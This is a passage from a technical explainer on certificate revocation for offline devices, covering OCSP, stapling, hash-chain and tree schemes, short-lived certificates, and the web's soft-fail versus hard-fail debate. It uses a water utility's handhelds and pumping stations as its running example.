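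OCSP is the standard format for these statements. *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, the IETF's current profile for large systems, by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, includes a sample response of 931 bytes. Schanck's Clubcard for a million certificates averaged 11,122 bytes, about as much as 12 such responses. A verifier that meets more than a dozen holders between updates would download less with the Clubcard than by fetching a response for each holder. The verifier downloads nothing if the holders bring the responses themselves.

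### What a request and a response contain

Suppose a station with a working link receives a command from handheld 4F21 on the morning of day 5, the day after the CA revoked the handheld's certificate. The controller checks the certificate's signature and dates, then sends a request to the responder, the CA's OCSP server.

| Message | Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Certificate identifier | Hashes of the CA's name and public key, and the serial number | Water company CA, 4F21 |
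| Request | Nonce (optional) | A random number for the responder to repeat | None |
| Response | Response status | Whether the responder could answer | Successful |
| Response | Produced at | When the responder signed the response | Day 5, 06:05 |
| Response | Certificate identifier | The same hashes and serial number | Water company CA, 4F21 |
| Response | Certificate status | Good, revoked or unknown | Revoked on day 4 |
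| Response | This update | The latest time at which the responder knew the status to be correct | Day 5, 06:00 |
| Response | Next update | The time by which newer information will be available | Day 5, 14:00 |
| Response | Signature | The signature of the CA or of a responder it has authorised | ECDSA with SHA-384 |

In the base standard, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), the status "good" means at a minimum that the CA has not revoked any current certificate with that serial number. The CA may never have issued one. "Unknown" means that the responder has no information about the certificate, and the verifier may try another source, such as a CRL. Error messages such as "try later" have no signature, so an attacker on the network can forge them.

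Before relying on a response, the verifier checks that it covers the right certificate, that an authorised responder signed it and that its "next update" time has not passed. The "this update" time must also be "sufficiently recent", a term the standard leaves each verifier to define. In Li and Feigenbaum's rule, "this update" is the fresh time *f*, and the verifier's definition of "recent" is the limit *d*.

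The responder's own certificate takes up 591 of the 931 bytes in the sample response. The verifier needs it because the CA has delegated the signing to a separate key. A thief could steal that key too, and checking its status through OCSP would require another response signed with another key. To avoid this, Ito and colleagues recommend that verifiers skip the check and that CAs give responders relatively short-lived certificates.

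### Signing on demand and signing in advance

A responder that signs on demand can report a revocation as soon as the CA records it. It can also copy the verifier's nonce into the response, which ties the response to one request, as *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension* (Sharma, 2024) explains. But the responder must produce a new signature for every query.

A responder that signs in advance produces one response per certificate for each period, and ordinary web caches can serve copies. Ito and colleagues give an example of a response valid from 01:00 on 19 March to 01:00 on 21 March. A verifier that requests the status on 20 March receives a response that is already a day old and may reuse it for another day. If the CA revoked the certificate an hour after the responder signed, a verifier relying on that response could accept a stolen key for 47 hours. The responder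 cannot include a nonce because it signed before the request arrived. Under the profile, verifiers therefore accept responses without one and rely on the dates.

Signing responses in advance was common on the web. In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues surveyed responders in 2018 and found that 245 of the 483 whose dates they could read signed responses in advance. The median response was valid for about a week. Eleven responders used validity periods of over a month, and the longest was 1,251 days.

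They also compared OCSP responses with CRLs from the same CAs. The recorded revocation times matched in well over 99% of cases, but one responder gave times between seven hours and nine days later than the CRL. Five responders returned "good" for at least one certificate that the CA's own CRL showed as revoked. One of these CAs, QuoVadis, explained that it kept separate databases for OCSP and CRLs, and that the OCSP database had rejected some certificates because they contained too many names. An OCSP response can be more recent than any CRL, but only if the CA updates its responder promptly and keeps each response's validity period short.

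### Stapling and the missing response

With stapling, the holder fetches the response about its own certificate and presents the two together. On the web, the holder is the website's server and the verifier is the browser. The server sends both items during the handshake that opens a connection under TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Ito and colleagues note that stapling lets a client validate a certificate without a network connection, and that the method suits any client-server protocol.

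Suppose the technicians' handhelds collect a response valid for 24 hours at the depot each morning. In the earlier example, detection, revocation and publication took up to five days. The last "good" response would expire at most a day after that, so the exposure window would be no more than six days, compared with 14 for the nine-day list. A broken satellite link wouldn't lengthen the window because the station doesn't use it. The thief can fetch "good" responses as easily as the technician can, but only until the responder receives the revocation.

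The controller must also refuse any handheld that presents no response. Browsers could not do this on the web because many honest sites did not staple. *X.509v3 Transport Layer Security (TLS) Feature Extension* (Hallam-Baker, 2015) addressed this with a certificate field, usually called Must-Staple, that commits the server to stapling. A thief cannot remove the field because the CA signs the certificate. If a browser that supports Must-Staple asks for a response and receives none, it must treat the certificate as invalid.

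| Method | When the holder must be online | When the verifier must be online | If no status arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list | Never | Before each list expires | The verifier's policy decides |
| Live OCSP query | Never | At the time of use, unless it has a cached response | The verifier's policy decides |
| Stapling | Before each response expires | Only to look for a missing response | The verifier's policy decides |
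| Stapling with Must-Staple | Before each response expires | Never | The verifier refuses |

The station in the valley needs the arrangement in the last row. The water company might not need the Must-Staple field, since it could program every controller to require an OCSP response from every handheld.

Must-Staple has limits. Someone who obtains a certificate from a CA by fraud can ask for one without the field. A CA can prevent this for certificates issued by its subordinate CAs by putting the field in the subordinates' own certificates, which obliges them to include it in everything they sign. The CA must also publish the first OCSP response before it releases a new certificate, or verifiers will reject the certificate. As Chung and colleagues explain, ordinary stapling covers only the holder's own certificate. If someone steals a subordinate CA's key, an offline verifier needs to learn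 of that revocation another way. An extension lets the holder staple several responses, but few had adopted it by 2018.

### Micali's hash chain

Cryptographers worked on shrinking these statements long before stapling. In the simplest plan, the CA signs a statement about every unexpired certificate every day, but Slagell and Bonilla consider this too much work for the CA. They describe a method by the cryptographer Silvio Micali that needs less computation because the CA reveals a secret number each day instead of signing anything.

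The method needs a one-way function *F*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For each certificate, the CA picks two secret numbers, *Y*₀ and *N*₀. If the certificate lasts 365 days, the CA applies *F* to *Y*₀ 365 times to get *Y* and applies it to *N*₀ once to get *N*, then puts *Y* and *N* in the certificate. On day *i*, if the certificate is still good, the CA publishes

*Y*ᵢ = *F*³⁶⁵⁻ⁱ(*Y*₀).

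The verifier applies *F* to this value *i* times and checks that the result is *Y*. If the CA has revoked the certificate, it publishes *N*₀ instead, and the verifier checks that *F*(*N*₀) = *N*.

In this example, a certificate lasts four days and *F*(*x*) is the remainder when *x*² + 1 is divided by 101. This toy function is easy to reverse, but it shows the steps. The CA picks *Y*₀ = 7 and *N*₀ = 20. Applying *F* repeatedly to 7 gives 50, 77, 72 and 34, and applying it once to 20 gives 98. The certificate therefore contains *Y* = 34 and *N* = 98.

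| Day | Value the CA publishes if the certificate is good | The verifier's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 → 34 |
| 2 | 77 | 77 → 72 → 34 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 → 77 → 72 → 34 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 → 50 → 77 → 72 → 34 |

Suppose the CA revokes the certificate on day 3 and publishes 20. A thief who kept the day 2 value, 77, can compute 72 and 34 from it, but needs 50 to pass the check on day 3. With a real one-way function, only the CA can supply that value. A dishonest server between the CA and the verifier can't forge a value either; it can only withhold one.

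In Micali's design each value is 100 bits, or about 13 bytes, so a handheld could collect one each morning and show it to an offline controller. The controller must know the date to apply *F* the right number of times.

Slagell and Bonilla have two objections. First, the CA has to protect secret numbers for every certificate, perhaps tens of thousands of them, from dishonest staff, and a few signing keys are much easier to guard. Second, the CA has to fix the update interval when it issues the certificate. A company that wanted hourly updates for a year would need chains of 8,760 steps, and a controller might have to compute nearly all of those steps for a single check.

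### Trees and accumulators

Paul Kocher's certificate revocation trees, from 1998, need only one signature for all of a CA's certificates. Suppose the CA has revoked numbers 30, 47 and 81. It divides the serial numbers into four ranges, each of which is a leaf of the tree:

- Leaf A: 1 to 29 are good
- Leaf B: 30 is revoked, and 31 to 46 are good
- Leaf C: 47 is revoked, and 48 to 80 are good
- Leaf D: 81 is revoked, and all higher numbers are good

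The CA hashes each leaf, then hashes A's result together with B's and C's together with D's. It hashes those two results together to get the root, which it signs and dates. To prove that certificate 35 is good, its holder presents leaf B, the hash of leaf A, the combined hash of C and D, and the signed root. The verifier recomputes the root from the first three and compares it with the signed one. Any server can hand out these proofs without a signing key, because a false leaf would produce a different root.

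Doubling the number of revocations adds only one hash to each proof. The CRLs collected in 2015 for RITM, a related system, contained 1.38 million revocations. A single tree of that size would need 21 hashes per proof, or 420 bytes with RITM's 20-byte hashes. The proof is larger than one of Micali's values, but the CA doesn't have to store secrets for each certificate.

Accumulators shrink the proof further. *Lattice-Based Accumulator and Application to Anonymous Credential Revocation* (Kemmoe, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen, 2025) defines an accumulator as a compact representation of a set in which every element has a short proof of membership, called a witness. Some accumulators can also prove that an element is absent, which holders of good certificates need if the set contains the revoked ones. *AccuRevoke*, a 2025 design for the web, has proofs of about 21 bytes for membership and 61 for absence.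 Servers close to users generate these proofs, using cryptography that splits the signing power so that verifiers can trust third-party responses.

Proofs of absence take the most computing, and *AccuRevoke* uses graphics processors to speed them up. An accumulator's value changes when the CA revokes another certificate, so old witnesses no longer match it. A handheld would still have to collect a new witness regularly, as with an OCSP response, and the controller would need an authenticated copy of the matching value. For a fleet that can already carry 931 bytes, saving several hundred of them may not justify the more complex cryptography.

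### Status added along the way

A device on the network path can attach the proof if neither end can fetch it. *RITM* (Szalachowski, Chuat and colleagues, 2016) places an agent on a gateway or at the entrance to a data centre. The agent keeps a copy of every CA's revocation tree. When a server sends a certificate, the agent adds a proof of the certificate's status to the message. The browser doesn't have to trust the agent, because the CA has signed the tree's root.

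The CA shows that the tree is current by including the end of a hash chain in the signed root and revealing one earlier value in each update period. This is Micali's method with one chain per CA instead of one per certificate, which removes most of the secrets that worried Slagell and Bonilla. The browser rejects proofs older than two periods, and a period can last from ten seconds to a day. The agent also sends new proofs during long connections, so the browser can drop a connection if the CA revokes the certificate partway through.

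The browser must know to expect a proof, or an attacker can route traffic around the agent. The agent also has to read the certificate as it passes, but TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate. Szalachowski and colleagues acknowledged that such protocols would have to expose the certificate or an identifier for it. An agent would help the water company if the station's gateway had a connection that the controller could not use, but it would not help in the valley.

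### Why the web withdrew from OCSP

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP responders on 6 August 2025. The announcement, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025), gives privacy as the main reason, since OCSP queries show a CA which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of the queries, but it could have done so by accident.

The service was also expensive to run. At its peak in early 2025 it received about 340 billion requests a month and over 140,000 a second. For ten years Akamai, which runs a worldwide network of caching servers, had donated the capacity to answer most of them. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that Akamai served 62% of all revocation responses, and criticised this dependence for creating single points of failure.

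According to SecureW2's *OCSP vs CRL*, the CA/Browser Forum stopped requiring CAs to offer OCSP in August 2023 and made CRLs mandatory. In July 2024, Let's Encrypt announced that it intended to end OCSP support, and *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) set out the timetable. From 7 May 2025, new certificates no longer contained the OCSP responder's address, and Let's Encrypt refused all requests for Must-Staple. The certificates that still had the address expired within the next three months.

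Some software outside browsers still depended on OCSP, and Aas warned operators of private networks to check that their software would work without it. Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025) postponed the CA's removal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because users had asked for more time.

Most of these reasons concern live queries from browsers. Stapling avoids the privacy leak because the CA receives requests only from the website's server. It also reduces the load, since a busy site can fetch one response and give it to all its visitors. Let's Encrypt dropped Must-Staple because few browsers supported it and popular web servers handled stapling so badly that sites risked going offline.

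### Was stapling a bad idea or badly built?

Defenders of stapling reply that the design was sound and that a few organisations never implemented it properly. Their best evidence is a 2018 study by Chung and colleagues, who tested each party that Must-Staple depends on.

Researchers sent hourly requests to 536 responders from six locations around the world for over four months. More than a third of the responders had at least one outage, usually lasting a couple of hours. São Paulo had the highest failure rate, at 5.7% of requests. In April 2018, a two-hour failure at the CA Comodo left about 163,000 of the million most popular websites without a working responder, as seen from three of the six locations. But a typical response was valid for a week, so a server that kept its current response could easily have lasted through a two-hour outage. The researchers therefore concluded that responders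 were not the main obstacle.

The server software was a bigger problem. They ran their own responder and tested the two leading programs, Apache and Nginx.

| What the server should do | Apache | Nginx |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a response before the first visitor connects | No, the visitor waits | No, the visitor gets no response |
| Discard a response that has expired | No | Yes |
| Keep a valid response if the responder fails | No | Yes |

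Apache's last fault could take a Must-Staple site offline during a brief responder outage, even if the cached response still had days of validity left. The browsers all requested stapled responses, but only Firefox, on desktop and Android, rejected a Must-Staple certificate that arrived without one. The others accepted the certificate and did not query the responder themselves.

None of these faults is inherent in OCSP. In *Feature request*, a discussion of whether Chromium should support Must-Staple, Chromium's developers replied that the feature was not fundamentally flawed but that user data showed it was "not quite ready for prime time". Chung and colleagues thought relatively few parties would have to act to make it ready, but those parties had little reason to go first. A browser that enforced Must-Staple would have shown errors on sites with faulty servers, and few users were asking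 server developers for repairs, since only about 30,000 of 113 million valid certificates had the Must-Staple field. Aas was still reporting the same problems in 2024, six years after the study.

The water company controls the CA, the handhelds and the stations, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone else to act, but it still has to choose how long each response lasts. If a handheld renews its response halfway through the period, a seven-day response can survive a 3.5-day outage but gives a thief up to seven days. A 24-hour response limits the thief to a day and survives a 12-hour outage, which is longer than most of those in the 2018 study, but it locks out any technician who spends a full day out of range. A handheld that has to fetch a response every morning could instead collect a new one-day certificate, leaving its software only one document to keep current.

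## The case for letting credentials expire instead of revoking them

If a handheld collects a new certificate every morning, the pumping station doesn't need separate status messages or a policy for when they're missing, because it already checks expiry dates. But the company has to accept that any handheld that can't reach the CA will soon stop working.

### Rivest's argument against lists

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, argued that we can in most cases. A verifier that accepts a bad certificate bears the risk, so he thought the verifier, not the CA, should decide how recent the evidence must be. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may want evidence of employment that is at most a day old, which it can't get if the company issues its revocation list weekly. Rivest concluded that periodic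 lists are wrong in principle, because the CA's schedule limits how recent any verifier's evidence can be.

Rivest also thought the holder should supply the evidence. The holder can contact the CA as easily as the verifier can, and may be able to show the same evidence to other verifiers. A busy server can ask for evidence less than a week old and then do nothing more until the holder returns with it, which makes the server harder to overload. Rivest made an exception for a verifier that needs the status at that moment and has to ask the CA itself. In all other cases, a holder that has to get something recent from the CA might as well get a new certificate.

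Some CAs may not want to reissue certificates that often, so Rivest suggested giving each certificate three phases. The water company's CA could guarantee a certificate for the first two days, expect it to remain good until day 30, and rule out its use after that. Verifiers don't need to check anything further during the first two days. Between then and day 30, a station with little at stake could accept the certificate, while a more careful station could send the technician back for a newer one.

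Rivest handled stolen keys separately, because a new certificate confirms that a technician still works for the company but not that the technician is the only person with the key. He proposed "suicide bureaus" that would collect notices declaring a key compromised, each signed with that key. If no notice had arrived, a bureau would give the key's holder a dated "certificate of health". This certificate does the same job as a stapled OCSP response, so for stolen keys Rivest replaced the revocation list with another status message, not with expiry alone.

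### McDaniel and Rubin's reply

McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"*, argued that many objections to revocation lists came from Rivest's assumptions about where people would use them. They analysed three settings and found that lists were the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some of them. They also designed "revocation on demand", a list-based method, to show that lists can deliver timely status.

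The two sides also disagreed about who bears the risk. Li and Feigenbaum recount McDaniel and Rubin's example of a shopper who sends a credit card number to a fake copy of a shop's website. McDaniel and Rubin thought the real shop had more at stake, because it could lose its reputation while the shopper's liability is limited. Li and Feigenbaum sided mostly with Rivest, because the shop can recommend a standard but only the shopper's browser can enforce it. An insurer that covers the shopper's losses can set the standard and refuse claims from customers who didn't follow it.

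Li and Feigenbaum agreed that lists are efficient when a few well-connected verifiers deal with many holders, as when employees log in to a company's internal web server. Suppose 10,000 employees use two such servers, which require evidence no more than a day old. With daily certificates, the CA has to issue 10,000 a day, while with a daily list it only has to serve two downloads. They thought lists unsuitable for browsers, which are numerous and each check few certificates, though Clubcards have since made lists small enough for them.

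Revocation lists also remain useful when only the verifier has a connection, because a technician who spends a week in the field can't renew a certificate that expires daily.

### Four-day certificates for the web

*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) describes a working system that applies the idea to websites. A site that pays for a year of service receives a web address instead of a year-long certificate. Its server checks that address every day for a new certificate. Each certificate is valid for four days, the average time browsers kept an OCSP response. If a download fails, the server still has a certificate with a few days left.

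The CA can sign each certificate on request, using hardware that limits signing to a few days ahead, or it can sign batches in advance with a key it keeps offline. To revoke a site's certificate, the CA deletes the site's template or its remaining pre-signed certificates, so the next download fails. The prototype loaded new certificates into the Apache web server without interrupting visitors.

Topalovic and colleagues claimed that short-lived certificates protect users at least as well as OCSP. If certificates last four days, someone who steals a site's key can use the last certificate issued for up to four days, about as long as they could use a saved "good" OCSP response. Markham (2014), in *Short-lived certs*, made the same comparison for Mozilla using three-day periods. Short-lived certificates also had a practical advantage because browsers already warned users about expired certificates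 but usually allowed a connection if the OCSP check could not be completed.

Some CAs disputed the comparison. Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro argued that OCSP would report a stolen key to the vast majority of users, because attackers would rarely bother to supply an old response. In *Short Lived Certificates* (2012), Langley replied by asking whether Hall meant an attacker who had the key and was intercepting the user's connection. Such an attacker can already block the OCSP query. A contributor to *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, a 2015 debate in the CA/Browser Forum, still saw some value in live checks, because an attacker's attempts to defeat them might reveal the attack. The contributor also objected to creating certificates that nobody could revoke, and suggested short-lived certificates with Must-Staple instead.

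The CA/Browser Forum's rules now allow what that contributor opposed. Ristić writes in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that certificates lasting up to seven days can omit revocation information. The argument about live checks doesn't apply to an offline pumping station, which can't perform them. A four-day certificate therefore gives a thief the same maximum time there as a four-day stapled response.

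Old certificates can undermine the scheme. If the water company switches from one-year to four-day certificates but keeps the same keys, a thief who steals a key can present a one-year certificate issued last month, which is still valid. Topalovic and colleagues suggested that browsers remember which sites had switched and reject long-lived certificates from them. The water company could program its controllers to reject any certificate whose start and expiry dates are more than four days apart.

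### Certificate lifetimes in late 2026

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that site operators must request them and that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many operators haven't fully automated renewal. Google Trust Services also issues six-day certificates and, as Helme notes, lets customers choose other lifetimes in one-day steps.

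Few sites seem to have switched to shorter-lived certificates. In July 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* still said that the "vast majority" of its certificates lasted 90 days. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026* reported that 86.6% of certificates had lifetimes of 47 to 100 days.

Default lifetimes are falling more slowly. Helme describes the industry's maximums in *The First Reduction in Their History* (2026), and Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives the CA's own schedule.

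| From | Let's Encrypt default | Industry maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 90 days | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 90 days | 200 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 64 days | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 64 days | 100 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 45 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 45 days | 47 days |

Operators who want 45-day certificates sooner have been able to request them since May 2026. A lifetime of 45 or 47 days is too long to replace revocation after a theft, but it helps with planned changes. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject public certificates from any CA that signs with P-256, a common type of key. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted about one in four unexpired certificates under such CAs. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so sites can replace them at an ordinary renewal.

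Certificate lifetimes may become much shorter. Google plans to put Merkle Tree Certificates, its choice for protecting websites against quantum computers, into production by the end of 2027. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) advises site operators to prepare by automating renewal.

Many organisations are not ready even for 47-day certificates. *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey by the CA Sectigo in which 61% of organisations automated half or fewer of their renewals. Automation can also fail if it runs on a fixed schedule. A server that renews every 60 days would have four days to spare with a 64-day certificate, but with a 45-day certificate it would spend 15 days of every 60 with an expired one. *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of 64-day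 certificates in which current renewal programs renewed around day 42, though some older setups of one program, acme.sh, can renew after expiry.

### Lifetime, renewal load and outages

Let *L* be a certificate's lifetime and *R* the time left on it when the holder renews. Three results follow:

- After the CA stops renewing, a thief can use the key for at most *L*.
- *N* holders make *N*/(*L* − *R*) renewals a day, with *L* and *R* in days.
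- The CA can be down for *R* before any valid holder's certificate expires.

A holder renews every *L* − *R* days and can survive an outage of up to *R* days. The longest exposure after the CA acts is the sum of the two, *L*. To shorten it, the company has to make holders renew more often or accept that they can survive only shorter outages.

Certbot, a free renewal program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, maintains 29 million certificates, according to *Long Live Short-Lived Certificates!* (Hancock, 2025). Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* explains that it renews a certificate with a third of its lifetime left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days. For realistic figures, the table applies this rule to all 29 million certificates. Its exposure column adds the four days that the water company and its CA took to detect the theft and decide to revoke. It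 adds no publication delay because the CA only has to stop signing.

| Lifetime | Longest exposure | Renewals per day | Outage tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 94 days | 0.48 million | 30 days |
| 64 days | 68 days | 0.68 million | 21 days |
| 45 days | 49 days | 0.97 million | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 10.7 days | 8.7 million | 80 hours |
| 1 day | 5 days | 58 million | 12 hours |

The last row equals about 670 renewals a second. Let's Encrypt's OCSP service once received far more requests than that, but caches answered most of them, while every renewal needs a new signature. With one-day certificates, the water company's 1,000 handhelds would need only 2,000 renewals a day.

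Real outages can be much shorter than these limits. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC because of a faulty CA certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt's Generation Y Intermediates Go Live Today* (2026). With the lifetimes in the table, no site's certificate would have expired during those 146 minutes. With four-hour certificates, each renewed halfway through, about a fifth would have expired before the CA recovered. An attacker might deliberately keep a CA offline for longer, so Topalovic and colleagues suggested having other companies distribute pre-signed certificates.

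Expiry can also limit the damage from a key theft that nobody notices, which neither revocation lists nor OCSP can do. If a handheld creates a new key pair at every renewal, a copied key stops working within *L*. The 2012 prototype didn't have this benefit, because its software checked that the public key stayed the same. Changing keys doesn't help if the thief can still get into the handheld and copy the new key.

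### When the holder misses a renewal

A station that misses a revocation list may accept a stolen key, but it can still serve every legitimate technician if its policy allows an old list. When credentials expire instead, a handheld that misses a renewal stops working even though nothing is wrong with it. The same would happen to an AI chip whose operating licence expired.

Such failures can happen during an emergency. If a flood cut the depot's connection for two days, one-day certificates would expire while technicians were closing valves. Spare handhelds wouldn't help if they had spent months in a cupboard without renewing their certificates. With a stored revocation list, both the regular and spare handhelds would still work.

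The company also has to allow for routine delays, as it would with stapled responses. If technicians visit the depot daily, a certificate has to last 48 hours to cover one missed visit, and about eight days to cover a week away.

Longer lifetimes are the simplest remedy, but they give a thief the same extra time. Rivest's principle can limit the damage, because a verifier can reject a certificate before it expires. The company could issue 30-day certificates and have each station set its own maximum age for them. A station that controls a town's drinking water could require a certificate issued within the past two days, while one that drains a field could accept any unexpired certificate. A stranded technician would lose access to the first station but not the second. Each controller would need a trusted clock, but it already needs one to check expiry dates.

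### Certificates loaded in advance

Another remedy is to separate issuing a certificate from activating it. The company could load each handheld with 52 encrypted one-week certificates at the start of the year. Each week the CA would publish a short activation message that lets every handheld except the revoked ones decrypt its next certificate. The controllers would check ordinary short-lived certificates and wouldn't need to receive the messages.

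*Binary Hash Tree based Certificate Access Management for Connected Vehicles* (Kumar, Petit and Whyte, 2017) describes a design in which one message can serve the whole fleet. For a fleet of eight handhelds, the CA picks a random number for each week as the root of a tree. It hashes the root in two different ways to make two branches, then does the same to each branch until it has eight leaves. Each leaf is the code for one handheld's certificate that week.

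If the CA has revoked nobody, it publishes the root, and every handheld computes its own leaf. If it has revoked handheld 3, it publishes three values: the branch above leaves 1 and 2, leaf 4, and the branch above leaves 5 to 8. All the other handhelds can get their leaves from these values, but handheld 3 can't, because nobody can run the hash function backwards to find the root.

With 1,024 handhelds and one revocation, the message contains ten values, or 160 bytes at 16 bytes each. A handheld needs only one of them, which would fit in a text message. The values don't need to be secret, so the company can broadcast them by radio to devices that can't send anything back. The CA does all its signing in advance, so it can publish the weekly message even if its signing system is down.

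A handheld that receives no message still stops working at the end of the week. The CA could release four weeks of codes before a long expedition, but if a thief copied the handheld's keys and certificates on the first day, those codes would work for the thief too. Activation messages make each renewal easier to deliver and use fewer resources, but the CA must still trade off how long a disconnected handheld keeps working against how long a thief can use stolen credentials.

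### Android's move from factory keys to expiring certificates

Android phones have moved from long-lived attestation keys to certificates that expire. Google has required attestation on new phones since Android 8.0, and manufacturers originally installed the private keys in the factory. To stop a key from identifying one person's phone, Google's rules let manufacturers install the same key in a batch of 100,000 or more phones. If someone extracted that key from one phone and Google revoked it, every other phone in the batch lost its valid key.

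Google's 2022 announcement *Upgrading Android Attestation* describes the replacement, remote key provisioning, which was optional in Android 12 and became mandatory with Android 13. The factory now records only the public half of a key pair that belongs to the phone's secure hardware, rather than installing an attestation key. The phone later creates its own attestation keys and requests certificates for them from Google's server. The server checks that the request comes from a phone the factory registered, then returns certificates that generally last up to two months.

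If Google learns that someone has compromised a phone, it can refuse to renew that phone's certificates without affecting the rest of the batch. The stolen attestation keys then stop working within about two months, if verifiers check the expiry dates. That is much longer than the lifetime of the six-day certificates available to websites, but it lets a phone spend several weeks offline and still attest.

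A phone left in a drawer for a year has only expired certificates, but it can get new ones the next time it connects because it proves its identity with the permanent hardware key. The water company's spare handhelds would need a similar key. If the renewal service accepted only an unexpired certificate as proof of identity, someone would have to re-enrol each spare by hand.

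## What to do when no status arrives: the web's record of accepting anyway

A controller should refuse a handheld whose certificate has expired, but a missing revocation status doesn't settle whether to accept or refuse. The certificate may look valid while the station's revocation list is out of date or its OCSP query goes unanswered. If the controller refuses the handheld (hard-fail), technicians can't work whenever the status service or the link to it fails. If it accepts (soft-fail), a thief who can cut the link can keep using a revoked key.

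Web browsers have faced this choice for decades and have nearly always accepted.

### Langley's argument against soft-fail

Chrome engineer Adam Langley tested how browsers behaved when revocation checks failed. In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), on his blog ImperialViolet, he describes a small program that relayed a browser's secure connections but answered every revocation check with a server error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only removed the special marking it gave to extended validation (EV) certificates, whose owners have passed stricter identity checks. Chrome 12 displayed a warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

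A year later, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a website's stolen key against a visitor, an attacker must intercept the visitor's connection to the site, and an attacker who can do that can usually intercept the revocation check too. A check that works 99% of the time may therefore still fail during an attack.

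ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) works through the places an attacker could be.

| Attacker's position | How the attacker gets past a soft-fail check |
|---|---|
| Near the victim, for example running a fake Wi-Fi network | Drops the OCSP query |
| In control of a country's internet cables | Drops the OCSP query |
| Near the website, or redirecting its domain name | Staples a "good" response saved before the revocation, or gets a new certificate |

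In 2011, Langley thought revocation would work against an attacker near the website, who can't reach the visitor's OCSP traffic. He later pointed out that CAs confirm who owns a domain by sending an email or looking for a file on the site, and an attacker who receives the site's traffic can pass either check. If the owner gets one false certificate revoked, the attacker can ask another CA for a new one.

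This last argument doesn't apply to the water company, because its CA issues certificates only to handhelds the company owns. The argument about blocking does apply, since a thief at a pumping station can disconnect the station's antenna.

Not everyone agreed that attackers could always block the check. On a mailing list in February 2012, the researcher Ralph Holz wrote that OCSP would still work unless the attacker could suppress traffic at the user's gateway. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that even a larger, more distant network could trick the user's internet provider into sending it the OCSP traffic. In *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, GRC, a small American software company, sided with keeping the checks and rated Firefox's certificate security above that of other browsers.

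Langley made an exception for signed software. Someone who emails a malicious program to a victim usually doesn't control the victim's network. To get past a soft-fail check, that attacker would have to gain control of it, which is much harder than sending an email.

### The case for availability

Langley also opposed the obvious remedy for soft-fail's weak protection, which is to refuse the connection when no status arrives. His reasons are the main ones browser makers have given.

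Hotel and airport Wi-Fi networks often show a login page before they allow any other traffic. If that page uses a certificate, the browser can't check its revocation status, because the network blocks the CA's servers until the guest logs in. A hard-fail browser would refuse the page, and the guest could never get online. Mozilla adds that a blocked OCSP request could delay a page for up to 15 seconds before the browser gave up on the request.

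A failure at a CA would affect far more people. Langley imagined Verisign, then a leading CA, corrupting its revocation database and needing six hours to rebuild it. Under hard-fail, large parts of the secure web would be down until it finished, and he feared that site owners would hesitate to use encryption at all. Attackers would also learn that they could take thousands of sites offline by flooding one OCSP service with traffic. The CAs would have to pay for defences, which Langley doubted they could afford.

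Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) disagreed in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They thought hard-fail would lead customers to pressure unreliable CAs, and that CAs could use ordinary caching networks to survive floods of traffic. Let's Encrypt's experience partly supports them. Figures Scott Helme obtained from the CA show that caches answered about 87% of its OCSP requests, which still left 18,000 a second for its own servers. Caching doesn't help the hotel guest, whose browser can't reach the caches either.

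Which policy does less harm depends on how often status goes missing for innocent reasons. Let *N* be the number of genuine commands a station receives in a year, *m* the share of them that arrive when the station has no current status, and *A* the number of attacks a year in which a thief uses a revoked key and blocks its status. Hard-fail is the better policy if

cost of accepting one thief ÷ cost of refusing one technician > *mN* ÷ *A*.

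Suppose a station receives 10,000 genuine commands a year, has no status for 1% of them, and expects one such attack every ten years. The right-hand side is then 100 ÷ 0.1, or 1,000, so hard-fail is worthwhile only if accepting a forged command does over 1,000 times as much damage as refusing a genuine one. If a better link reduced the gaps to 0.01% of commands, the ratio would fall to ten, so more reliable status strengthens the case for hard-fail.

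Nobody knows *A* for the web. Bruhner, Linnarsson and colleagues knew of no published measurement of how often attackers exploit revoked certificates (*Changing of the Guards*). Browser makers could count the pages that hard-fail would break, but they couldn't count how many attacks it would stop.

### What browsers did in 2015

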